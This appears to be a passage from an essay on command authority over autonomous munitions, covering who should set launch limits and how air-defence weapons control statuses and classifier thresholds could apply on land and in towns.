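A combat team headquarters has only a handful of people, who are busy fighting, and normally has no lawyer or targeting staff. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level", and armies usually place them at brigade or above. The major in command can call a legal adviser only if the radio works and there is time to explain the problem.

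A major also has a strong and honourable reason to take risks with a weapon that might save his soldiers. Deveraux argues that a planned attack in an area with civilians demands high certainty in identifying targets, but that less is enough if the enemy is overwhelming a position. He is right that a serious threat can justify more risk. However, an enemy attack is also likely to put frightened civilians on the road, and the commander must still do everything feasible to verify targets. The brigade officer who refused to extend the box was under less pressure than the major and could see more of the danger.

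Small units also can't detect rare faults. If a classifier makes one serious error in every 200 launches and each combat team launches ten munitions in a campaign, most teams will never see an error. A joint headquarters that receives reports of 2,000 launches will probably hear of about ten errors. The headquarters can recognise a pattern that looks like bad luck to each team, but only if the teams report their near misses.

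Pentagon leaders had similar fears about an earlier weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could search an area for ground targets and had succeeded in tests. According to Work, whom Deveraux quotes, leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search became larger or longer. If senior officials found those risks hard to accept even after years of testing, a major with twenty minutes to decide should not have to set the limits alone.

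Hill and Niemi's test gives the decision to the person who best understands the situation in time. No single level meets that test here, because brigade understood the wider area, battlegroup knew about the missing patrol, and the combat team saw the convoy first. Splitting the decision lets each contribute what it knows. A senior headquarters can set the outer limits while there is time to think, and the major can choose when to launch within them. In deep attacks, no combat team is watching the target and planners often have days to prepare, so the joint headquarters can reasonably both set the limits and decide when to launch.

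Splitting authority makes it easier for officers to assume someone else has checked. The orders for the bridge should therefore name the person who confirms that the patrol has returned, and require an actual answer before launch.

### Weapons control statuses for machines

Air defenders already use weapons control statuses to tighten or loosen permission to fire quickly, and an army could extend these statuses to autonomous munitions on land. Operators could change the status with a short message that soldiers already understand. The munition could also return to the strictest status automatically when its permission expired.

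| Status | Possible meaning for an anti-tank munition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Search and send images, but attack only on a specific order | Useless for attack without a link |
| Weapons tight | Attack only vehicles that it positively identifies as enemy tanks | It may recognise the model but not who is inside |
| Weapons free | Attack any tank that it has not identified as friendly | It treats captured tanks and its own mistakes as targets |

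These terms would need new definitions for autonomous weapons. A human crew on weapons hold may fire in self-defence, but an expendable munition doesn't need that exception because it has no life to protect. "Positively identified" is harder to define. A trained soldier applies it with some judgement, whereas software needs a numerical threshold, such as a classifier score of 0.99. Somebody has to choose the threshold and test how often the classifier is right at that score, because 0.99 doesn't necessarily mean 99 times in 100. The officials who approve the weapon should make that choice, since an officer at a bridge can't make it in the time available.

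The operators' screens must also show exactly what each status permits. Under weapons tight, for example, one type of munition might attack only enemy tanks while another attacks any tracked vehicle. If the screens do not show this difference, a commander who orders weapons tight could be misunderstood as badly as the director in Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

This system is much harder to apply in towns. Many aircraft carry transponders that answer an electronic challenge, and air defenders can publish safe routes for friendly pilots, but cars, ambulances and excavators have nothing comparable. Civilian vehicles also far outnumber tanks in most towns, so most of the vehicles a classifier flags may be civilian, as on the busy road. Weapons free would permit attacks on nearly all of them, and weapons tight would help only if the stricter threshold removed most of the errors.

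An army could keep munitions over a town at weapons hold, meaning that each attack needs a person's order. The enemy could then protect tanks by parking them among houses and jamming the link that carries the order, and soldiers might have to go in on foot to destroy them. A government that accepted this drawback could write the limit into its approval of the weapon, so that neither the brigadier nor the major could lift it when the fighting was going badly.
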